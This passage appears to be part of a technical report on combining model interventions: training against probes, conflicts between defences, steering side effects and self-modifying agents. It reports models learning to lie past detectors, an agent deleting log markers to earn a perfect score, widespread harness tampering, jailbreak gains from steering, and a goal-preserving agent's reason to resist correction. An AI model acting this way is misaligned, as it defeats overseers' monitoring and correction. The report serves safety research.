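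| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The held-out probes, which were not used in training, lost more accuracy when the preferences came from the text classifier than when they came from probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer answers with lower probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes detect. They ran each method once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the result needs repeating. In a second experiment, they sent gradients through a probe during supervised training on toxic comments. This reduced toxicity only from 38% to 35%, and the AUC of the probe used in training fell from 0.97 to about 0.95.

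Some training setups have produced models that evade the detector and keep the unwanted behaviour. Cundy and Gleave looked for the conditions that make this more or less likely, using 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the pairs and simulated people who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. A truthful answer was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies and its misses are random, a lie is worth on average

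2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1 whenever p is above one third, so even a poor detector should have made honesty the better policy. But when Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, more than 85% of its answers were deceptive once p fell below roughly 0.7, so the detector's misses can't have been random. With p above 0.9, the model usually stayed honest. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic values of p.

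With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception also fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased β, the weight on the KL penalty. This worked because the penalty kept the model close to a reference model that was already honest.

Wong and colleagues confirmed that it matters whether a monitor's errors are random by simulating monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These matched or outperformed real probes and language-model judges that had been at least as accurate before training. The shop's engineers could therefore learn little from a high AUC in January about how well the probe would work as part of the reward.

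### The case for keeping interpretability out of training

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should never train on such signals. If an AI produces an output X by some method M, and people can study M with an analysis technique T, Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X and never on M or T. People use T to find out that a model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so they can no longer see what the model is doing where they most need to. Mowshowitz was responding to research on models' written reasoning but applies the rule to interpretability in general. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect.

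Mowshowitz also warns that companies have an incentive to train on T, because it makes a model look better immediately, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people. He adds that a small amount of such training may give good results even if more of it would not, because a model can usually learn to behave well more easily than it can learn to fool the monitor. This second point is a serious objection to experiments that last 50 steps.

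Defenders of training against a monitor reply that regularisation and refitting can preserve the signal. The evidence supports them for harmfulness, dishonesty, toxicity and sycophancy in small and medium-sized models, where new linear probes nearly always worked after training. They can also argue that training only on the output (X) is not safe for the monitoring technique (T) either, since training against a text classifier damaged Wehner and Fritz's probes more than training against the probes themselves. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) accepts some loss, arguing that training on one signal can be a good trade if other reliable ways of monitoring remain, and that the real danger is training on all of them.

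Refitting the probe, however, requires labels that stay correct as the model changes. Researchers have such labels for harmful answers but not for hidden intentions, the kind of property that most worries people who want to keep interpretability tools out of training. In all these experiments, researchers could also check the behaviour without the probe. Without that check, they could not tell whether a fall in the probe's score meant that the behaviour had become rarer or that the probe had stopped detecting it.

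Repeatedly refitting a linear probe during training may also make another linear probe a poor independent test, since similar probes have already guided the training. Fel and colleagues showed this risk in a small artificial network by repeatedly removing the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they recalculated the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe could still detect the feature between removals. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe could still detect the feature and the network still used it. The language models in the harmfulness experiments stayed readable even though the researchers refitted the probe after every step. However, those runs were short and used a penalty, which is gentler than complete removal, so they do not rule out the same outcome in longer training.

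### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most informative test would use a different kind of monitor from the training probe, one that is not used in training or to choose checkpoints. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of held-out monitoring. Wehner and Fritz held out probes, but these were linear and on the same layer as the probes they trained against, so a change that defeated one could easily defeat the others. Fel and colleagues set out a more demanding sequence: the original probe, a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text.

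Researchers would also need to know, without relying on the monitors, whether a model has a bad habit. They could build models with a known bad habit, train some of them against a probe, and ask auditors who don't know which models were trained this way to find the habit with the held-out monitors. If the auditors did as well on the models trained against a probe as on the others, even after thousands of training steps, the case for a complete ban would be much weaker. If the habit remained but the auditors missed it more often in the models trained against a probe, Mowshowitz's rule would look right, at least for that kind of training.

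The tests would have to include larger models, since none of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave give reasons why scale could make models either more or less honest. Lie detectors that read activations become more accurate as models grow, which should favour honesty. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, so a few undetected lies in the training data could teach them that lying is rewarded.

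## Grids and surveys of combined methods

Most of the experiments on steering and fine-tuning tested one pair of methods in one order. Glass and colleagues, for example, steered their models and then fine-tuned them. A grid study pairs several methods of each kind, applies each pair in both orders and measures how well each method still works after the other. Testing a single pair can show that two methods interfere, but a grid can also show whether the interference comes from one method, a particular combination or the order.

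### Two measures for a pair of methods

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model:

- Knowledge editing gives the model new answers to factual questions. They used fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, which calculates a change to the weights directly.
- Compression makes the model cheaper to run. GPTQ and AWQ quantise the weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT prune them, meaning that they set a share of the weights to zero.
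- Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge. Gradient ascent makes unwanted text less likely, gradient difference does the same while preserving predictions on other text, and RMU disrupts the activations that unwanted text produces.

None of these methods is runtime steering or preference fine-tuning, so the grid is only indirect evidence about the online shop. The grid's measures would still work for any pair of methods.

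Suppose an engineer edits a model and also compresses it. The edits succeed 90% of the time if compression comes first, but only 60% of the time if editing comes first. The first measure, order-free error, is how far the better order falls short of a perfect score:

order-free error = 1 − max(0.9, 0.6) = 0.1

The second, order sensitivity, is the difference between the two orders:

order sensitivity = |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3

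Kolbeinsson and colleagues plot the scores for each order as a curve across a range of compression levels. Order-free error is the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the two curves. Lower is better for both. Bristol's relative gain is a similar comparison for loops that run at the same time.

The published equation for order-free error contains a minimum where the text describes a maximum. With a minimum, the error in the example would be 0.4. The paper's results fit only the maximum. For MEMIT edits and Wanda pruning, Kolbeinsson and colleagues report an error of 0.05, which implies a score of 0.95, and a sensitivity of 0.24. If 0.95 were the lower score, the higher one would be 1.19, but no score can be above 1. So 0.95 must be the higher score, and the lower one is 0.71.

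An engineer needs both the order-free error and the order sensitivity, since the order-free error can be low even when one order fails badly. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined LoRA edits with gradient ascent, the order-free error was 0.00 but the order sensitivity was 1.0, because one order preserved every edit and the other preserved none.

### Compression, edits and unlearning

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and ten batches of 50 edits. The table gives results for five of the twelve pairs of editing and compression methods, at 25% pruning or 4-bit quantisation. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

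| Editing and compression | Order-free error | Order sensitivity | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, AWQ | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT, AWQ | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MEMIT, Wanda | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning, GPTQ | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA, GPTQ | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Compression generally weakened edits, and stronger compression weakened them more. AWQ and GPTQ are both quantisation methods, but LoRA edits survived AWQ almost intact and largely failed with GPTQ. Knowing that a model has been quantised is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to its edits.

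Whether it was better to edit or compress first also varied. Pruning before editing usually preserved more edits than pruning afterwards. With quantisation, it was better to edit before GPTQ but after AWQ. Engineers usually have to decompress a model before they can edit it, so Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed the model again after editing, using the same method. "Compressing first" therefore usually meant compressing twice, and the second compression may explain some of the difference between orders.

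Unlike editing, unlearning mostly worked better before pruning. RMU was less effective on a model that had already been pruned, especially a heavily pruned one. If these results hold when all three methods are combined, the best order is to unlearn first, then prune, then edit.

General benchmarks showed almost none of these effects. Across the twelve pairs of editing and compression methods, order-free error stayed between 0.40 and 0.42 on MMLU but ranged from 0.00 to 0.42 for edit success. Wanda and MEMIT had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on MMLU, although the order changed edit success by 24 percentage points. MMLU contains few questions that a small set of edits would affect, so a stable score is weak evidence that the edits survived. The shop could make the same mistake if it checked each new version of its model with a general test and assumed that the steering still worked.

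Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated the experiments on two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. The unlearning results were similar across models, but the editing and compression results varied more.

Later work on compression has looked for a rule that predicts which order of methods works better. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) found that the advantage of quantising first grew as pruning became more severe relative to quantisation, and that order mattered more in smaller models. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) adds a third method, distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, and tests combinations on four model designs.

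Two methods can be applied in two orders, three in six and five in 120. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) tests every order of a set of tokens, each of which requests one property of an answer. It reports the largest difference in accuracy between any two orders, which is the most accuracy an engineer could lose by choosing the wrong one.

### A grid of safety, privacy and fairness training

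A newer grid is closer to the shop's situation because it includes preference fine-tuning. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used two defences for each of three goals:

| Goal | First defence | Second defence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO on safe and unsafe answers | CAT, which trains the model to stay safe when its inputs are perturbed |
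| Privacy | NPO, which makes private text less likely | RMU, which disrupts activations for private text |
| Fairness | Unbias, which unlearns stereotypes | Task-vector editing, which counteracts a weight change linked to bias |

Each pair combined defences with different goals, in both orders, which gave 24 sequences per model and 144 in total. To measure interference, they calculated the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one undid:

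relative regression = (risk after both − risk after the first)/(original risk − risk after the first)

If the first defence cuts the rate of harmful answers from 60% to 20% and the second then raises it to 30%, the relative regression is 10/40, or 0.25. A negative value means the second defence reduced the first risk further.

In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defence achieved its own goal but undid some of the first defence's benefit. Only 31 of these losses exceeded a tenth of the benefit. Meng, Chen and colleagues trained each sequence once, so some of the small losses may be due to chance.

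When CAT followed fairness training, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness benefit in each of the twelve tests, which is too consistent to be chance. Fairness training after CAT undid some of the safety benefit in only six of twelve tests. An engineer who needs both would probably do better to train for safety first, but would still have to measure safety again after the fairness training.

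Other results depended on the model or the method. NPO after DPO undid 70% of the safety benefit in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but made the 7-billion-parameter one safer. In the smallest Llama model, NPO raised the rate of harmful answers from 46.7% to 51.0% after DPO, but lowered it from 29.5% to 25.9% after CAT. MMLU scores mostly stayed close to their original level here too.

A single defence can also cause cross-coupling. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured nine risks in 32 models, each with one defence. Of 166 tests for effects on other risks, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually an increase. In four cases they also gave the original model the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. This did not reproduce the increases, so the defences themselves probably caused them.

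Some of the increases did not show up in easy tests. A model could seem to protect private data when researchers asked for it directly, yet reveal more than before under an attack designed to extract it. A company that checks for side effects with only a few simple questions may therefore miss them.

### Predicting conflicts without testing every pair

Testing a grid of combinations takes many experiments, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, looked for a way to predict conflicts from how the methods work. From earlier studies, they identified two ways a later defence can make an earlier one ineffective. The later defence may remove something the earlier one relies on, or overwrite the earlier one's changes. They built these conditions into a flowchart called Def\Con.

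Watermarking followed by adversarial training meets the first condition. To watermark an image classifier, its owner adds a small white patch to some of the training images and gives them a chosen label. The classifier learns to give that label whenever it sees the patch. If the owner later suspects that a model is a stolen copy, they can show it images with the patch and check for the label. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor, and it is normally a weakness that attackers exploit. Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to ignore small manipulations of an image, also suppresses the response to the patch, and the owner loses the proof of ownership.

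Def\Con predicts a conflict between two defences that act at the same stage (before, during or after training) if the later one changes the whole model or dataset. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict when the earlier one depends on a weakness that the later one repairs. A simpler rule treats any two defences that act at different stages as compatible. This rule is wrong about the watermark and adversarial training, which conflict even though the watermark goes into the data before training and adversarial training happens during it.

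Duddu and colleagues tested both rules on 30 new combinations, using two small image classifiers. They scored each rule by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| Rule | Compatible pairs identified | Conflicting pairs identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
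| Def\Con, after adjusting settings | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The last row differs because adjusting the defences' settings removed one conflict. On the same 30 pairs, that change would raise the simpler rule's score only to 37%.

The 86% figure is based on few conflicts, and all five that Def\Con predicted involved a watermark followed by a method for removing backdoors. In one of these, fine-tuning on clean images reduced the watermark's success rate from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

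The test also provides almost no evidence about the second condition, overwriting. Duddu and colleagues left out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training, where Def\Con would have predicted overwriting. Def\Con also missed an apparent case of overwriting, in which pruning a classifier after adversarial training cut its accuracy on manipulated images from 77% to 46% on one dataset and from 37% to zero on the other. It missed this case because the flowchart checks for overwriting only within a stage, and pruning happens after training.

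The two conditions are more useful to the shop than the flowchart is. The first resembles the problem of a stale monitor, and the second is override. Sunday's training changes the whole model, so the engineers should expect either problem even though steering, monitoring and training happen at different times.

### When two objectives pull the weights in different directions

Duddu and colleagues also describe defences with opposing objectives. Adversarial training moves a classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, while training for equal treatment of groups moves it closer. If engineers use both, each update may undo part of the previous one.

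The gradient of an objective gives the direction in which a small change to the weights improves it fastest. (For a loss, which training tries to lower, the direction is reversed.) Suppose a model has only two weights. The best direction for safety is (3, 1) and the best direction for privacy is (−2, 2). To find the effect of a small step on an objective, multiply the matching entries of the step and the objective's gradient, then add the results. A step in the privacy direction changes safety by

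3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4

times the step size. The gradients conflict because this number is negative.

| Step | Effect on safety | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only, (3, 1) | +10 | −4 |
| Privacy only, (−2, 2) | −4 | +8 |
| Both added together, (1, 3) | +6 | +4 |
| Privacy with the conflicting part removed, (−0.8, 2.4) | 0 | +6.4 |

Training can improve two objectives even when their gradients conflict. Here, training on privacy and safety together improves both, while training on privacy alone after safety training has finished makes the model less safe. In the last row, an engineer subtracts the part of the privacy step that lies along the safety direction, which keeps 80% of the privacy gain without reducing safety. All these figures hold only for small steps, since the gradients change as the weights move.

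Meng, Chen and colleagues made a related measurement after preference training, using activations instead of gradients. They first found a difference-of-means direction for each risk. For each test prompt, they measured the movement a along this direction during the first defence and the movement b during the second. They then calculated

compatibility = (sum of a × b)/(sum of a²)

A value of −1 would mean that, on balance, the second defence moved the activations back as far as the first had moved them forward.

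In the smallest Llama model, applying RMU after DPO gave a compatibility of −1.69 and removed 31% of the safety benefit. Applying them in the reverse order gave +0.39, and the privacy benefit grew slightly. Across 11 selected sequences, compatibility was negative in the eight where the first defence lost some of its benefit and positive in the other three.

Only the sign of the compatibility was informative. One sequence had a compatibility of −0.05 and lost 70% of the first defence's benefit, while another had −1.32 and lost less than 5%. Movement along one direction therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result also doesn't show that the gradients conflicted at every step, because the comparison covers only the models before and after each defence.

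Preventing the opposing movement helped, which is better evidence that it matters. In six sequences, Meng, Chen and colleagues repeated the second defence with a penalty on movement against the first. The losses, previously as high as 70%, disappeared in all six, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its benefit. On Sundays, the shop might be able to protect earlier safety training in a similar way. It would need to store activations from before and after that training, and to know which directions to protect.

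### Side effects of steering at run time

Runtime steering causes cross-coupling too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then tested them on 17 datasets. They summarise side effects as entanglement, the root mean square of the changes in every score that steering was not meant to affect. The changes are squared so that gains don't cancel losses. If four such scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(25/4), or 2.5 points.

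Social behaviours, including sycophancy, were among those that changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Steering a model to answer harmful requests also made it more sycophantic. Reasoning scores hardly changed (entanglement was below 2%), so a company that tested only reasoning would again have missed the damage. Some side effects had no obvious connection with the target. For example, steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

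Applying the steering vector only when a condition is met did not always help. Steering Llama this way against hallucination still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that stronger steering generally has larger side effects. No method that steers activations had a stronger effect than a written instruction without also having larger side effects overall. The table compares the instruction with a difference-of-means vector on the smaller model. Each vector or instruction was meant to add a concept to the replies, and the figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2.

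| Method and language of the prompts | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Instruction, four other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Vector, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Vector, four other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The vector worked equally well in other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. If the shop tested its steering only on English conversations, it could underestimate the harm to customers who write in other languages.

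Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores as a side effect, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that behaviours share directions inside the model, because general damage from steering would not depend on the vector's sign.

Refusal shares directions with other behaviours. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, both alone and with simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by forbidding it to apologise or refuse). Depending on the vector, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50 (the paper writes these changes as percentages).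 These vectors were applied while the models answered, whereas Tang and colleagues found changes in refusals after steering a model during training.

In Qwen2.5-14B, a vector for self-awareness raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak. Most changes without a jailbreak were smaller, typically under 15 points.

Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between the steering vectors and the direction associated with refusal. In the five larger models, the cosine between the two predicted a vector's effect on one kind of jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction typically reduced the changes in success rate by only 15–25%. For Qwen2.5-14B under the same jailbreak, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap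 is therefore a good warning sign but explains only part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

The tested sycophancy vectors generally pointed away from refusal, and steering with them made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The shop steers in the opposite direction, so its model may become safer but also refuse more harmless requests. This is an inference, although a vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. The engineers could check by counting how many ordinary questions the model refuses with the steering on and off.

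Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler and colleagues (2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, and the difference did not show in overall scores. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so a vector aimed at one behaviour also affects others.

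*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), an earlier study of a single model, fits this explanation. It found that RLHF seemed to bring the model's representations of different social biases closer together, perhaps because the model had learned to treat them all as topics to refuse. If training generally has this effect, the shop's vector could cause more side effects after each round, even if it still reduced flattery by the same amount.

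## Systems that modify themselves

In the experiments on steering and fine-tuning, researchers chose each change, and the model had no access to the steering vector, the probe or the tests. A system that modifies itself may be able to change all of these. Suppose the online shop lets its customer-service agent rewrite the software around the model and keeps every edit that raises customers' ratings. One edit makes replies faster by skipping the step that sends activations to the probe. Ratings rise, so the shop keeps the edit, and the probe no longer flags anything. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the shop judges edits only by their effect on ratings.

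The cumulative risk of such accidents grows with each edit. If each edit has a 2% chance of disabling the probe and nobody checks, the chance that the probe still works after 50 edits is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If disabling the probe also tends to raise ratings, the chance is lower still.

### Whether an agent would keep its goal

An agent might also be able to change its own goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this possibility in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function or policy it will use from then on.

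Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. As an invented illustration, suppose a win is worth 1, any other result is worth 0, and the agent expects to win five of its next ten games. After the replacement, it would have no reason to play well and would win only one. Whether it makes the replacement depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

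| Agent | Utility function used to judge future games | Does it foresee playing worse? | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | No | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | Yes | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because the new one gives every game the maximum score, and it would do so even if it foresaw that it would then play badly. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because losing nine games in ten is a bad result by its current standard.

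Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. At each step, if a new policy would do worse after some possible observation, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so the agent doesn't adopt it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that assumes an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

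The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent that protects its utility function will also resist engineers who want to correct a mistake in it. The theorem's guarantee covers only the utility function. If the shop's agent is realistic and values ratings, and steering against flattery lowers them, it has a reason to remove the steering. This application to steering is an inference, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result also does not rule out an agent that alters the chess program to report wins that never happened.

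*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats methods such as RLHF as signals that an agent learns from, and argues that unrestricted self-edits can make the agent so flexible that a limited amount of correction no longer generalises. For example, two points are enough to determine a straight line but not a curve, because infinitely many curves pass through them. Åström gave a similar explanation for the drift in adaptive controllers.

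### Agents that rewrite their own code

Practical systems rarely calculate expected utilities. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats the following loop:

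1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks and gives more tasks to agents that do well.
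5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original agent. SWE-bench tests repairs to real software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as more precise editing tools and repeated attempts at a task. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which is good evidence that it had not just learned to exploit one benchmark.

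In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault. When a conversation became very long, the language model sometimes wrote fake tool output without running the tool. It might report that all the tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating the log. Each agent was scored from 0 to 2, and received a 2 if it never faked a tool's output and used real tools throughout.

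One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another, agent 114, scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers from the log despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none even though the fault was still there.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They report, without giving figures, that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Agents could still defeat the hidden detector because it relied on markers in code they could edit. Agent 114 removed the markers altogether and received a perfect score.

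### How often self-improving agents tamper with their tests

Agent 114 is only one example, so it does not show how common such edits are. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for them in the published records of five systems. The harness is the code around a model that runs it, tests it and records the results. They counted an edit as tampering if it broke one of seven requirements, for example that a recorded score must match the real one or that a test set must be complete. They did not judge intent. They used GPT 5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to audit the records.

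| System | What it changes | Rounds with tampering flagged | Flags per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs of other agents | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including how it improves itself | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | Its research workspace | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These percentages are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues inserted known cases of tampering into real changes, each paired with a harmless edit in the same place. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A round can contain many edits. If it had ten harmless ones and the auditor's errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. The false-alarm rate on ordinary edits may be lower,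 since most of them resemble tampering less than the harmless edits in the test did. The audit therefore gives good evidence that tampering occurs in several systems but only a rough idea of how often.

Flagged edits also persisted. The best agents at the end of the runs carried an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Some of these edits dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds. Each new agent inherits its parent's code, and an edit that inflates an agent's score makes that agent more likely to become a parent.

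*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit its own self-improvement procedure. Its developers withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They acknowledge that this keeps the answers from leaking but does not stop the agents from gaming the score used during the run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two other recent systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents with a measure based on whole lines of descent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is working on a task, which leaves engineers no natural pause in which to retest it.

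Self-modification does not always lead to more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system whose designers used one signal for an agent's work on a task and another for selecting between agents. They then tested successive agents on a kind of programming task not used in selection. The original agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32%. An agent designed by people also cheated in 39%. The sample is small, with a fall from 21 cases to 12, and the researchers could not identify which edits were responsible. But the result suggests that the choice of score matters more than self-modification itself.

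### Models that update their own weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data. Their method, SEAL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. The software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit with LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers train it to write self-edits like those that led to the best answers.

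Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Its self-edits raised accuracy to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Training data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower accuracy of 46.3%.

A self-edit's quality depends on the weights it will change. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a reward measured on an earlier version of the model can therefore be wrong for the current one, just as a stale monitor can be. They avoided this problem by measuring the rewards again in each round.

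The SEAL paper also tested successive self-edits. The model updated its weights after each of eight passages, then answered questions about all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed. Each update partly overrode the previous ones, and the reward did not discourage this because it depended only on the newest passage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much forgetting each self-edit causes, and rejects or scales down edits that cause too much.

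A model can lose safety training in the same way it loses facts. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, even when their problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one model, a round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

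SEAgent, which trains itself to operate a computer, showed a similar loss of safety. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), the share of risky tasks it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

### Agents that change their memory, tools and workflow

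An agent's behaviour can change as much when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of programming tasks three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with these strategies in its prompt. In a separate experiment, a program called AFlow improved another agent's workflow over 20 rounds, guided only by that agent's score on programming tasks. The last column shows the effect of adding an instruction for the first agent to treat its memories only as references and for the second to pay attention to safety.

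| Change and measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

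The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers separately, then combined them or chose the best. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the more dangerous one. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the final answer is a refusal only when all three are, the workflow will refuse with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%. This rough estimate is close to the measured 5.6%, although three answers to the same request are not really independent. The workflow could therefore have removed most refusals without making the model itself any less likely to refuse.

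Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues tested an agent after every ten conversations. It stayed safe for about 50 conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By the test at 60 conversations, its safety had dropped sharply. If the shop tests for safety every Sunday, the test might come days after the harmful change.

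In another test, the researchers gave seven leading models invented memories in which a questionable habit had always worked well. One medical agent, whose memories favoured reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases, but never without the memories. The figure measures how easily such memories influence a model, not how often they arise, because the researchers wrote them to be misleading.

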